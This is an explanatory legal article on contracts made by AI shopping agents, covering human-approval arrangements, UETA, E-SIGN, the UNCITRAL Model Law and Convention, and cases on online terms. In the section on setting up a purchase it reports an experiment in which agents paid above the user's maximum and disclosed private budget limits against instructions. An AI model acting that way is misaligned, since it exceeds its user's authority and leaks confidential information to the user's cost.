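# Human Approval in Contracts Made by AI Agents, from Click-to-Accept to Fully Automated Deals

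## How an agent makes a contract and where a person can step in

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and people and firms now use them to buy things. An agent can search shops, compare offers, haggle, fill in an order form and pay. At some point in this process, a contract forms between the user (the person or firm the agent works for) and the counterparty. The user may have approved that particular deal, may have had a few hours to stop it, or may learn of it from a receipt. This depends on how the supplier, the company that provides the agent, has built the product and on what the user has told the agent to do.

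Machines took part in contracts long before AI agents did. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, sets out a scale that starts with the parking machine, which passes on terms that a person fixed in advance. Further along, an airline's pricing algorithm sets a fare that the airline may not know when the ticket sells. In algorithmic share trading, software acts for both buyer and seller. AI agents go further, because they can settle terms that nobody could have worked out from their instructions. The United Nations' trade-law body, UNCITRAL, has a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template statute that states may enact. In its guide to that law, UNCITRAL (2025) noted that businesses were using automation mostly for routine, low-risk deals and for deals inside a framework that both sides had already accepted, such as an online platform.

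### What a contract needs

Suppose Mara tells an agent to buy a refurbished phone for at most €400. For the purchase to happen, one party must make an offer and the other must accept it. An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other party can complete the deal by saying yes. A reply that changes the terms usually counts as a new offer. On shopping sites, the buyer often makes the offer. In many legal systems, a listing only invites orders, the order is the offer, and the shop accepts it by confirming the order or shipping the product. So when Mara's agent presses the order button, it may have made only an offer, which the shop still has to accept.

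Neither step requires a court to find out what anyone was thinking. Courts judge intention largely from words and acts, so a buyer who clicks "buy now" while thinking about something else has still agreed. Gilbert + Tobin suggests that intention may even be easier to prove between two AI agents than between two people, since the software leaves a full record of its messages. That record proves what the software sent, but it is not enough by itself to attribute the message to Mara.

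When one person buys through another, the law of agency supplies that link. The person who gives the instruction is the principal. Actual authority covers what the principal has allowed, and apparent authority covers what the principal's own conduct leads the other side reasonably to believe the agent may do. If Mara sends her brother with the same instruction and he pays €450, he has exceeded his actual authority, and whether the sale binds her depends on what the seller could reasonably conclude from her behaviour. Software doesn't fit these rules well because an agent is expected to be a legal person. The "agent" in "AI agent" is an engineering term and doesn't determine the software's legal status.

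Gilbert + Tobin discusses two ways round the difficulty. The legal academic Lauren Scholz would treat the program as a "constructive agent", which applies the rules of agency to the contract without making the software a legal person. Another commentator, Oliver, finds this overcomplicated and argues that whoever sets up a program to make contracts has already made an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Under Oliver's approach, a court doesn't have to ask what the program believed, but the user gives nearly all of their assent at set-up. That is a problem if the instructions are vague, because, as Scholz points out, they may not show enough intention to support a promise. Mara's instruction is exact about the money but leaves almost everything else open.

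The Model Law treats the validity of an agent's contract separately from its attribution. Validity is whether the law recognises a contract at all, and attribution is whose contract it is. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes the software's act by the procedure the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. If a thief gets into Mara's account and has the agent order a phone, the dispute will be about attribution. If Mara herself has the agent order something that the law forbids anyone to sell, the order is hers, but there is no valid contract.

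### The purchase, step by step

Mara starts by setting up the agent. She accepts the supplier's terms, which form a contract separate from any purchase, stores a card and an address, and gives her instruction. She can most easily control the outcome at this stage, by naming the models she would take, the condition, the sellers she trusts and a date after which the agent must stop. It also matters whether the price limit is set only in the instructions or also on the card. Gilbert + Tobin describes an experiment in which AI agents shopped online for a mobile phone and paid substantially more than the user's maximum 10% of the time, rising towards 20% with a mid-range budget. A card that declined anything over €400 would have blocked such purchases, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

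The agent then searches for phones, gathering listings and discarding most of them. Mara can ask for a shortlist, strike out a seller or pick the phone herself. If she picks it, the agent's remaining work is close to clerical.

Negotiation may follow, since sellers of used goods sometimes haggle. Mara can set an opening bid, watch the counter-offers or take over. Her involvement at this stage can prevent harm that a later approval would not reveal. In the same experiment, the agents routinely disclosed private budget limits even though users had told them not to, and a seller who knows Mara's limit is €400 has little reason to accept €340. If the agent then brings her a deal at €395, she sees a price within her limit and cannot tell how much the leak cost her.

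Before the order, the shop displays its terms on price, delivery, warranty and returns. It usually also has a set of standard terms with a box to tick or a button to click, which lawyers call clickwrap. The agent can show Mara all of this, summarise it, or click through and show her only the phone and the total.

Accepting an offer, or placing an order for the seller to accept, is a separate technical step, as the checkout tools from the e-commerce company Shopify show. According to The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*, agents in a buyer's browser get three tools: one reads the checkout, one changes details such as the address or delivery option, and one places the order, but only after the buyer has authorised it. An agent can therefore do everything up to placing the order, then wait for the buyer's authorisation.

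Payment is another separate act, involving a bank and a card network, and approving it does not always conclude the contract. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that OpenAI cautions users of the new wallet that an approved payment does not necessarily mean an order has gone through, so they should look for the retailer's confirmation. A contract can also precede payment. A firm that buys on account owes the price from the moment of the contract, so if a manager first sees the deal when the invoice arrives, the firm already owes the money.

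After delivery, Mara can inspect the phone, complain about a cracked screen or send it back. Software can also act at this stage. UNCITRAL counts changing a contract, ending it and using the remedies it provides as parts of performance that an automated system may carry out. *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026) lists returns among the things AI assistants already do.

Mara's last chance to step in is to withdraw from the contract. EU consumer law generally lets someone who buys online from a business withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. US law has no general equivalent for online sales. Unlike approval, withdrawal comes after the contract is made, so Mara must notice the purchase, object in time and return the phone. The EU right also doesn't cover some of the things people would most like an agent to book, such as a hotel room for a fixed date.

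### The main arrangements

Suppose the agent finds a suitable phone at €370. What happens next depends on which step, if any, has to wait for a person.

Under per-deal confirmation, the agent prepares each deal but concludes it only after the user approves. Mara sees the model, the seller and the total on her screen. The agent orders the phone if she taps "approve", but not if she ignores the message.

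A supplier can set the agent to ask for approval only above a price threshold. Mara lets the agent buy on its own up to €250 and wants to approve anything more expensive. It would have ordered a phone at €230 without asking, but at €370 it stops and asks her. A seller she has never used or a purchase that renews every month could also trigger a request for approval.

With an objection window, silence lets a deal go ahead instead of blocking it. The agent tells Mara at noon that it will buy the phone at six o'clock unless she stops it. She is on a flight with her own phone switched off, so the agent buys the phone at six without hearing from her.

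With standing authority, the user sets limits in advance and the agent makes deals within them without asking again. Mara set her limits on Monday: refurbished, at most €400, by the end of the month. The agent placed the order at 3 a.m. on Thursday, and she found the receipt at breakfast.

Standing authority can be broad or narrow, and the spending limit is only one measure of its breadth. UNCITRAL distinguishes software that performs predefined actions from AI systems that act towards predefined objectives. Earp-Thomas makes a similar distinction in shopping, between systems that buy when preset conditions are met and agents that receive a goal and find transactions themselves. If Mara had named an exact phone and a target price, the agent would only have had to decide when to buy. Her actual instruction lets it choose the make, condition, battery age and seller, within the same €400 limit.

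In a fully automated deal, no person on either side approves the contract before it is made. Mara's agent bids €350, the dealer's pricing software counters with €370, her agent accepts and the dealer's system confirms. Nobody at the dealer knows of the sale until someone packs the box. Mara's own process is the same as under standing authority. It would also be the same if a clerk at the dealer checked each order before confirming it, but the deal would then not be fully automated.

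The degree of human involvement can differ between the two sides and between parts of the deal. Suppose Mara's agent negotiates the price alone, accepts the dealer's standard terms without showing them to her, and waits for her fingerprint before paying. She has given it standing authority over price and terms but kept per-deal confirmation for the payment. A supplier could truthfully advertise this as human approval of every purchase, even though no person on her side has seen that the warranty excludes the battery. On the dealer's side, a lawyer may have written the terms two years ago while software changes the price every hour. Placing a process on the scale therefore means asking, for each side, who looked at the price, who looked at the terms and who released the money.

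### What the products do in late 2026

Agents that buy from other companies' shops mostly ask the user to confirm each deal. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. The wallet is open at first to US subscribers of the Pro plan, through personal agents that OpenAI calls dots. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the user allowed. Only after this approval does the card network issue a token, a stand-in card number that the agent uses to pay. The shop's standard terms are not on the list of what the user reviews. Meta's agent Muse asks for approval in a similar way, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information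 to ChatGPT* (2026). Amazon's "Buy for Me", which orders from other brands' websites, also has customers confirm the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method, according to a company description quoted by CBS News.

A narrow form of standing authority is also commercially available. Amazon tells customers that its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, will automatically buy a chosen item once it reaches their target price. The customer ticks a box in advance. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, a guide from when the assistant was called Rufus, the order then goes to the default card and address, the customer is notified afterward, and a request stays active for up to six months. Mara could use this only after choosing her phone. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), the same assistant can instead put items in a cart for the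 customer to review before checkout. The features of a single product may therefore need to be classified separately.

Amazon's auto-buy also gives customers 24 hours to cancel. Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* found this period in the fine print, and Techlicious confirmed it from Amazon's FAQ in May 2026. It resembles an objection window, except that the 24 hours start after the order is placed, so the purchase has already been made and stands unless the customer cancels. None of these products tells the user about a deal and then allows time to object before making it.

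Approval above a threshold is still mostly planned rather than available. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI said users would be able to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* found no launch date. The wallet released in November requires the user's approval for every purchase. Older accounts of shopping in ChatGPT often describe Instant Checkout, which OpenAI retired in March (Fortune, 2026).

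Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents make purchases without asking for approval, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Visa's Jack Forestell, quoted in The Next Web, has described how this might happen. After a thousand approvals, the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?"

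## Whether a deal binds when no person approved it

Mara's agent ordered a phone at 3 a.m. while she slept. If she regrets the purchase, she may argue that there is no contract because nobody on her side agreed to that deal. On its own, this argument usually fails. Nearly every US state has ruled it out by statute, the United Nations has a treaty and a model law to the same effect, and English and German courts have reached similar results with ordinary contract law. Mara may still have other grounds for escaping the contract. The hard cases are those in which a ground seems separate but actually depends on the lack of human approval.

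### Classifying a process

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA) defines an "automated transaction" as one that the parties conduct or perform at least partly by electronic means, and in which no individual reviews the acts or records of one or both parties in the ordinary course of forming the contract, performing it or fulfilling an obligation under it. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action, or to respond to electronic records or performances, without review or action by an individual.

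Under these definitions, a transaction is automated even if only one side uses automation, so UETA's category is much wider than fully automated deals. The drafters' official comment gives two examples. A person who orders books from a bookseller's website takes part in an automated transaction, because the bookseller's machine takes and confirms the order. So does a carmaker whose computer sends orders to a supplier, even if an employee of the supplier reads and accepts each one.

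The words "in the ordinary course" refer to how a process normally runs, so a shop's side is still automated if its staff open one order in a hundred to look for fraud. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has almost the same definition of an electronic agent, but it refers to review or action by an individual "at the time of the action or response". An accountant's review of the day's purchases every evening does not count because it happens after that time.

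UETA's drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They also foresaw software that would learn from experience and devise new instructions for itself, and they expected courts to read "electronic agent" broadly enough to include it. They therefore anticipated AI agents that choose their own route to a goal, although they offered no special rule for them.

Article 1 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting defines an "automated system" as a computer system capable of acting "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". UNCITRAL's guide explains that "necessary" is there to prevent the inference that a system stops being automated once people oversee it. For example, if a phone dealer's software closes sales by itself while a manager watches a screen and can halt it, the software is still an automated system because it doesn't need the manager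 in order to sell. The wording is awkward, since it could also describe a system that acted without a review it should have had.

The 2005 UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts defines an automated message system as one that acts without human review "each time" it starts an action or responds. UNCITRAL intends this definition and the Model Law's to be consistent, but the Model Law's newer wording makes it harder to argue that a system falls outside the Model Law because someone happened to be watching when it made a particular deal.

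Article 1 also covers deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input, and non-deterministic ones, whose output nobody can predict in a particular case. UNCITRAL left out the words "autonomous" and "decision" so that nobody would read the law as attributing a will to software.

Taken together, the definitions suggest five questions to ask about any process:

1. Which acts make the contract, such as an order and its confirmation, and does a person or software carry out each one?
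2. Would the software still carry out its act if nobody looked?
3. Does a person review that act as a matter of routine, or only now and then?
4. Does the review come before the act, while the reviewer can still stop it?
5. Does the software follow fixed rules, or does it work out for itself how to reach a goal?

A person may review one side of a deal but not the other, or one act but not the next. Under per-deal confirmation, Mara must tap to confirm her order, so a person reviews her side. If the dealer's software confirms the order by itself, UETA still treats the transaction as automated. With an approval threshold of €250, a purchase at €230 is automated on her side and one at €370 is not. Under standing authority, her side is automated however carefully she wrote the instruction, because she reviewed only the instruction, not the order.

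An objection window is harder to classify. The agent can go ahead without Mara, which makes it an automated system under the Model Law. Under UETA, much depends on what users ordinarily do with the notices. A person arguably reviews each deal if users read the notices and let most deals through, but nobody does if the notices go unread. A supplier that wants to describe its objection window as human review would need to know whether users read the notices.

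A wrong answer has little effect on validity. A process outside the definitions falls under general contract law, and a deal that a person approved doesn't need a special rule to be upheld. The fifth question doesn't affect validity under these texts either, but it is important to the arguments about consent discussed below.

### The rules on validity

In one of the two situations covered by Section 14 of UETA, the parties' electronic agents may form a contract by interacting, even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts version is the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*. Under this rule, Mara's agent and the dealer's checkout could form a contract in the 3 a.m. purchase even though neither Mara nor the dealer knew about the deal.

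A contract may also form when a person deals with an electronic agent, including when the person does something they are free to refuse and which they know, or have reason to know, will cause the software to complete the transaction. Examples are a shopper pressing "place order" on a website and Mara tapping "approve" before the dealer's software completes the deal. Because "reason to know" is enough, a customer can't get out of the contract by claiming not to have realised what an ordinary order button does.

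Some states have reworded the section. The Arizona Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts* provides that the parties may form a contract through the interaction of their electronic agents. The effect is the same, but this wording makes it clearer that the software is not a party. Both versions leave the terms of the contract to the law that otherwise applies to it.

Because section 14 uses the word "may," it allows two programs to form a contract but doesn't create a presumption that they have. If Mara's agent offers €350 and the dealer's software replies with €370, they have no agreement, just as two people would have none. UETA also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

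New York never adopted UETA, so the federal E-SIGN Act matters more there. Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, which contains the Act's electronic agent provision, a court may not refuse to give effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming, creating or delivering it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If a thief uses Mara's account, the order is hers only if some other body of law, usually state law, attributes it to her. A state can displace the federal rule within its borders by enacting UETA, as section 7002(a) provides.

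Article 12 of the 2005 Convention covers contracts between a person and an automated message system and contracts between two such systems. A court may not deny such a contract validity or enforceability solely because no person reviewed or intervened in each of the system's actions or the resulting contract. The Convention applies only where the parties have their places of business in different states, and it excludes purchases for personal, family or household purposes, so it could not govern Mara's phone. It could govern an order from a German factory's software to a Thai supplier if the law of a state that has joined the Convention applied.

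Article 5 of the Model Law extends this rule to protect both the contract as a whole and the individual steps that software takes in making or performing it. UNCITRAL gives the example of an insurer's system that rejects a claim under a policy. The system's message has legal effect even though no employee saw it. The protection doesn't depend on who runs the system, so it also covers a purchase through an agent that a supplier operates on its own servers, which is how most consumer agents now work. A separate optional paragraph deals with contracts that software performs but did not make. Some delegates wanted it for smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a contract. Others feared it would imply that such contracts had been invalid before.

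Under Article 6, a contract is not invalid merely because its terms are in computer code or depend on data that keeps changing, such as a market price. Two firms can therefore let their software agree on "today's exchange price plus 2%" without either program setting a fixed sum.

EU law has no rule this specific. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to let people make contracts electronically, but it has no article on contracts that nobody reviewed. Whether a buyer like Mara is bound depends on national contract law, subject to the consumer rules that still require certain information or a certain act from a person.

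### What "on the sole ground" leaves open

These rules remove only the objection that no person approved the deal. A court can still strike down the contract for any reason that would defeat one between two people, for example because the goods are illegal to sell, the terms are too vague to enforce, the user is a child, or one side lied or made a mistake that contract law recognises. UNCITRAL says the aim is to avoid separate rules for contracts with and without human involvement.

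The parties may also have agreed to require a person's approval. Suppose a hotel chain and a laundry supplier sign a framework agreement under which orders above €50,000 need written approval from the chain's purchasing manager. The chain's agent places an €80,000 order without that approval, and the supplier's software accepts it. Article 5 does not prevent the chain from disputing the order, because the chain is relying on the agreement and not merely on the absence of a human. The guide gives a contractual requirement of human involvement as an example of a ground that is still available. The clause would not cover a €20,000 order, so an objection that no manager saw that order would fail.

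Legislation can have the same effect. Under Article 2, the Model Law does not override any rule on the design or use of automated systems, and the guide lists laws on AI, personal data and consumer protection as examples. If a statute forbids software from concluding a certain kind of contract, that prohibition is the ground for refusing to enforce the contract.

Intention is a harder problem. Most legal systems require the parties to have intended to be bound, or at least to have appeared to. A defendant who can't escape a deal by arguing that nobody reviewed it might argue instead that nobody intended it, and offer the lack of review as the only evidence. If a court accepted that argument, Article 5 would have almost no effect.

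UETA's drafters wrote in their comment on section 14 that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine, so a contract can form without human intent at the moment of contracting. The Model Law has no equivalent. According to UNCITRAL, its working group considered a rule that would have required courts to look for a party's state of mind in the system's design and the circumstances in which the party used it. The group left it out because national laws differ so much on what state of mind they require, and it trusted judges to identify what matters in each case. A court that applies Article 5 sensibly should still reject the objection that no person approved the contract when it is recast as a lack of intent, but the court would have to work that out from the article's purpose.

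### How far the UN texts have become law

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), adopted without a vote, recommends the Model Law to all states. The resolution doesn't change any state's law, and there is no sign yet that a state has enacted the Model Law. A review by UNCITRAL (2026) lists six enactments of its model laws by five countries during 2025, none on automated contracting. A later enactment could have gone unnoticed, because UNCITRAL's general table of model laws has no column for this one. In a dispute today, Article 5 is most likely a persuasive international standard rather than a binding rule.

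The Convention has been adopted more widely. UNCITRAL's status table (2026) listed 21 parties in September 2026, including Singapore. El Salvador, Iran and Thailand joined in 2025. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada are not parties. The number of parties understates the treaty's influence. When UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in 2024, the Convention was in force in 18 states, but more than 30 had written its substantive provisions into their own legislation.

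Commonwealth states may also adopt the newer rules through a template statute. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes one that combines UNCITRAL's recent model laws, including the one on automated contracting, to make them easier to adopt.

In May 2026, the UNCITRAL secretariat presented an outline that merges six UNCITRAL instruments on electronic commerce, from the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce to the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2026). The draft clause on contract formation keeps the core of Article 5 and leaves open, in brackets, whether to cover contracts that software performs but does not form. The secretariat is also considering whether the Model Law's attribution rule could apply outside contracts. Some delegates had said earlier that a merged text should not discourage states from joining the Convention.

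At its session in New York that summer, the Commission made decisions about future work on the consolidation, automated contracting and other topics, according to UNCITRAL. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) reports that states supported the consolidation and told the secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and other bodies on model contract terms for automated contracting. ICLRC, a Russian research centre that attended as an observer, thinks it is too early to decide what form the merged text should take.

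The model terms may be more useful than the merged text to a firm designing a process now, because two companies can put agreed terms into a framework contract without waiting for a legislature. The terms can specify which messages count as orders, which system acts for which company, and which deals need a person's approval.

### How courts managed without a statute

In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Francis Thornton took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to a car park and drove in. He was badly injured in an accident when he returned for his car. The car park company relied on conditions displayed inside that excluded liability for injury, so the Court of Appeal had to consider when the contract had formed. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready for use, and that the customer accepts by using it. The customer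 is then "committed beyond recall", even if he objects. The other two judges also found for Thornton, although Megaw LJ preferred not to decide exactly when the contract was made.

No employee of the car park knew that Thornton had arrived, and nobody suggested that this prevented a contract. The company had agreed in advance to deal with any driver who came in. But the case gives limited support for contracts made by AI agents, because the car park had fixed its price and conditions beforehand and every driver got the same deal. Also, only the seller's side was automated, and the customer was a person who chose to drive in.

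In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), insurance brokers used software to place policies with insurers. The program applied an insurer's rules to each applicant's details, so the result varied between customers, and no one at the insurer considered the application. The High Court in London accepted that this process produced binding contracts of insurance. The insurers had held the software out as the means of making contracts, which is Lord Denning's reasoning applied to a computer. The decision carries less weight because it arose from a tax dispute, in which no insurer was trying to escape a policy and so none had reason to contest the point fully.

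The German Federal Court of Justice ruled on an automated flight booking in October 2012 (case X ZR 37/12). A customer was booking flights on an airline's website for himself and a companion he had not yet chosen. He typed "noch unbekannt" ("still unknown") in the boxes for the second passenger's name. The page warned that names had to match the traveller's identity document and could not be changed after booking. The airline's system processed the entry as a name and issued a confirmation. When the customer later tried to supply a real name, the airline refused. He travelled alone and claimed compensation for the unused seat.

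The court started from the principle that the airline, not its computer, makes the declarations sent through the booking system. It then held that the meaning of the customer's entry depends on how a human recipient could reasonably have understood it, not on how the software was likely to process it. A human reader would have seen that the customer wanted a seat for someone he would name later, which the booking page did not allow. The court found that the airline had not agreed to this, so there was no contract for the second seat.

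This German decision is a useful corrective to the English ones. It confirms that a company's automated messages count as its own statements, but the automatic confirmation in that case did not create a contract. Suppose Mara's agent writes "only if the battery is above 90%" in the box for delivery notes, and the dealer's system ignores the note and confirms the order. Under the German court's approach, the confirmation alone would not prove that there was a contract. A judge would read the form, the note and the confirmation as a sensible person at the dealer would have read them, and might find that the agent had asked for something the dealer never agreed to sell.

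### Why the user is bound

Under statutes and case law, a deal can be binding even when no person approved it, but the reason is less clear from these sources. Lawyers have offered several explanations, which lead to the same result for an ordinary purchase but to different results when the agent does something unusual.

The simplest explanation is that the software is a tool, so a person is bound by an order it sends just as they would be by one sent by fax. UNCITRAL's guide calls automated systems tools with no independent will or legal personality. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, likewise treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This explanation avoids any inquiry into the software's knowledge or intent. Its weakness is that a fax machine, unlike an AI agent, doesn't choose what to order. If an AI agent is only a tool,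 it is hard to see how it could exceed its authority, because a tool has none. Taken strictly, the theory would hold Mara to a purchase at €450 even though her limit was €400, unless another rule protected her.

Scholz's "constructive agent" theory supplies the missing limits by treating the software as an agent in the legal sense. Whether Mara is bound at €450 would then depend on apparent authority, as it would if she had sent her brother. In many legal systems, a human agent who claims authority he lacks must compensate the seller, but software has no money and can't be sued. If Mara is not bound, the dealer therefore bears the loss unless it has some claim against the supplier.

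Another explanation is that Mara consented when she gave her instruction. She agreed then to be bound by any deal of the kind she described, much as the car park agreed to deal with any driver who turned up. This fits standing authority closely, and it is close to what UETA's drafters meant when they traced intention to the programming and use of the machine. The outcome then depends on how broadly her consent is read. Oliver's open-offer approach would apparently extend it to €450. A narrower version would limit it to what she asked for, which would exclude the €450 purchase. But the dealer usually can't see her instruction, so the narrower version needs some protection for a seller who had no reason to suspect a limit.

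Under all of these explanations, Mara is bound to buy the phone at €370, because she used the tool, authorised the agent, or agreed in advance to a purchase like this one. Consent at set-up seems to explain best why she is bound. The tool theory explains how the order reached the dealer, but a person who has lost control of a tool has also, in a sense, used it. The order is Mara's commitment because she set the agent going in order to buy a phone.

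### The objection that nobody agreed to this deal

One objection to relying on advance consent is that neither party agreed to the specific deal. Mara agreed to have an agent find and buy a phone, but not to buy this phone, with this battery, from this dealer. Nobody at the dealer agreed to sell it to her either. If a contract binds because the parties chose it, there seems to be no basis for binding Mara or the dealer to this one.

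The complaint is stronger against AI agents than against parking machines. Someone who writes a fixed pricing rule has in effect decided every case it covers, but nobody has decided what an agent with a loose instruction will buy. UNCITRAL acknowledges that advances in AI have revived the question of whether unpredictable output can count as an expression of the user's will.

One reply is that courts go by outward conduct, not by what anyone was thinking. They do so largely to protect the other party, who relied on what they saw, but in a fully automated deal no person sees anything when the deal is made. If an AI agent orders a phone from a dealer at 3 a.m., the dealer's staff can hardly have been misled by a message none of them read. They rely on the order later, when someone packs the phone and turns away other buyers. The dealer also relies more generally on orders being binding, whoever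 or whatever sends them, because it runs its checkout on that understanding.

People have long bound themselves to deals they had not seen by delegating the decision. A bidder leaves a maximum price with an auctioneer and goes home. A company's buyer signs for ten tonnes of steel, and the directors never hear of it. These contracts are not considered invalid just because the bidder or the directors did not approve each one.

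Someone could still object that the company's buyer is a person who had the steel in mind and agreed to buy it, whereas nobody assented to Mara's contract. That difference is real, but it is less clear that it should decide whether a contract binds. The directors are bound because they gave the buyer authority to make purchases, and they would be just as bound if he had signed without reading. His attention protects the company against foolish purchases, since he might notice that the price is ten times the usual one or that the steel is the wrong grade. The lack of a human mind is therefore a good reason to worry about strange deals, but a poor reason to treat every deal as void.

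Commercial practice is also a strong reason to reject a rule that no deal binds until a person has looked at it. Suppose Mara and the dealer could both back out of the 3 a.m. contract. Mara would do so if the same phone were on sale elsewhere for €330 by Friday, and the dealer would if the market price had risen to €420. Each could wait to see which way the price moved before deciding whether there had been a deal. Firms that use software to buy parts or advertising thousands of times a day could not work like that, and consumers would often lose out because dealers watch prices more closely than they do.

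These replies are convincing when the deal is the sort Mara asked for, but they weaken as the deal moves away from that, and they don't show that she consented to everything her agent might do. A court can check a purchase against an instruction to buy a refurbished phone for at most €400, but "Get me something nice for my trip" gives it very little to check against. If the agent responded by buying a drone, it would be a stretch to call that Mara's choice. The optional Article 8 of the Model Law addresses some of these surprises by limiting when the other side may rely on an unexpected action, but its starting point is still that the action is attributed to the user.

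## Which terms bind when software clicks "I accept"

Whether a contract exists and what terms it contains are separate questions. Francis Thornton had a contract with the car park in Shoe Lane, but the conditions displayed inside were not part of it because he had no fair notice of them beforehand. Similarly, if an AI agent buys a phone for Mara, she may owe the dealer €370 without being bound by the dealer's standard terms. UETA settles only whether there is a contract and leaves its terms to ordinary contract law.

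The standard terms can matter more than the price. An automatic-renewal clause commits the customer to recurring payments. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often comes with a promise not to join a class action. Many customers discover such a clause only after suing over something else. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) describes a suit by consumers who say the company behind the SuperGrok chatbot tricked them into automatically renewing subscriptions. The company responded by invoking the arbitration clause in its terms.

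### The US test for online terms

American courts sort online terms by how the site asks for agreement. They routinely enforce clickwrap but usually refuse to enforce browsewrap, where the site treats mere browsing as agreement. Sign-in wrap lies in between. The site links to its terms and says that some action, such as pressing a button, means accepting them, but it doesn't require anyone to open the link.

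The main test comes from *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Under *Berman*, a site can hold a consumer to its terms if it proves that she actually knew of them. Otherwise it must prove that it gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and that she did something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously showed her assent.

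Stephanie Hernandez and Erica Russell visited websites offering free samples and gift cards, and each pressed a large green "continue" button. The websites had a statement in tiny gray type above the button that the visitor agreed to terms that included mandatory arbitration. When the two women later sued over unwanted marketing calls and texts, the defendants asked for arbitration. The court refused because the type was barely legible and the links didn't look like links. Visitors also weren't told that pressing "continue" meant agreeing, which the court said one more sentence could have fixed.

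In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied the test screen by screen. Katherine Chabolla had bought a discounted month of gym classes that renewed automatically, and she sued when ClassPass resumed charging her after the pandemic closures. She had clicked through three screens that mentioned the Terms of Use. On the first, the notice sat below a Facebook sign-up button that she had no reason to look at. The second said that she agreed "by signing up", but its only button read "Continue". The third said "I agree" above a button marked "Redeem now", without saying what pressing it would do. The majority concluded that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought three notices and three clicks were enough.

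The *Chabolla* court also considered the kind of transaction. Someone who opens an account can expect terms to govern the relationship, while someone making a one-off purchase has less reason to look for them. The company has to prove that the consumer agreed to arbitrate, so any doubt counts against it.

Small differences in wording and layout decide these cases. The National Law Review's *"Get More Info" Is Not an Agreement* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a California federal judge found a laser clinic's notice conspicuous enough but refused to treat a click on "Get more info" as assent. In October the Ninth Circuit reached the same result for a "Join Now" button in an unpublished ruling, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Arbitration in Rugs.com Case*. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*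 (2026) describes a case ClassPass won against another customer, who had logged in through Facebook on a screen with a clearer heading and bolder links. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* reports that one member of a 2025 panel disagreed with the test and urged the court to reconsider its earlier decisions.

All of these cases involved a person at the screen. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a user is bound by terms that an AI agent accepted. The nearest ruling is a preliminary injunction that Amazon won in March against Comet, an AI agent that entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed because Amazon itself had not authorised the access. She did not have to decide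 whether the customers had accepted any terms through Comet.

### When the user approves each deal

Under per-deal confirmation, Mara herself acts by tapping "approve". What she assents to depends on what her screen shows, and the supplier, not the dealer, designed that screen. If it shows only the phone, the dealer's name and the total, her tap is clear assent to buying that phone at that price. Under *Berman*, it is not assent to the dealer's standard terms, because the screen neither mentions them nor tells her that tapping accepts them. Even if the dealer displayed a flawless notice at its own checkout, only the agent encountered it. For the standard terms, the dealer has to rely on the agent's click, just as it would if the agent had bought the phone without asking Mara.

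The supplier could fix this by adding a sentence beside the button saying that approval means accepting the seller's terms, with a visible link to them. Mara would then be bound even if she never opened the link, just as shoppers are when they click past a proper notice without reading the terms.

Summaries are more difficult. If the agent's summary says "final sale, no refunds" and Mara approves, she knows about that clause, and the dealer can rely on her knowledge even if its own notice was too faint to pass the test. If the summary leaves out the arbitration clause, the dealer could argue that one standard term should have alerted her to others. She could answer that a list headed "key terms" gave her no reason to look further. The dealer would probably win this point if the summary came with a link to the full terms and a clear statement that approval accepts them. In *Berman*, the Ninth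 Circuit asked whether the visitors had agreed to the terms, not whether they knew of the arbitration clause in particular.

A summary can also be wrong. It might promise returns within 30 days when the dealer's terms allow none. The dealer neither wrote nor saw the summary, so it couldn't correct the mistake. A court that regards the agent as Mara's tool would probably hold her to the dealer's terms and leave her to pursue the agent's supplier. She has a much better case against the dealer if the agent copied the 30-day promise from the dealer's own listing.

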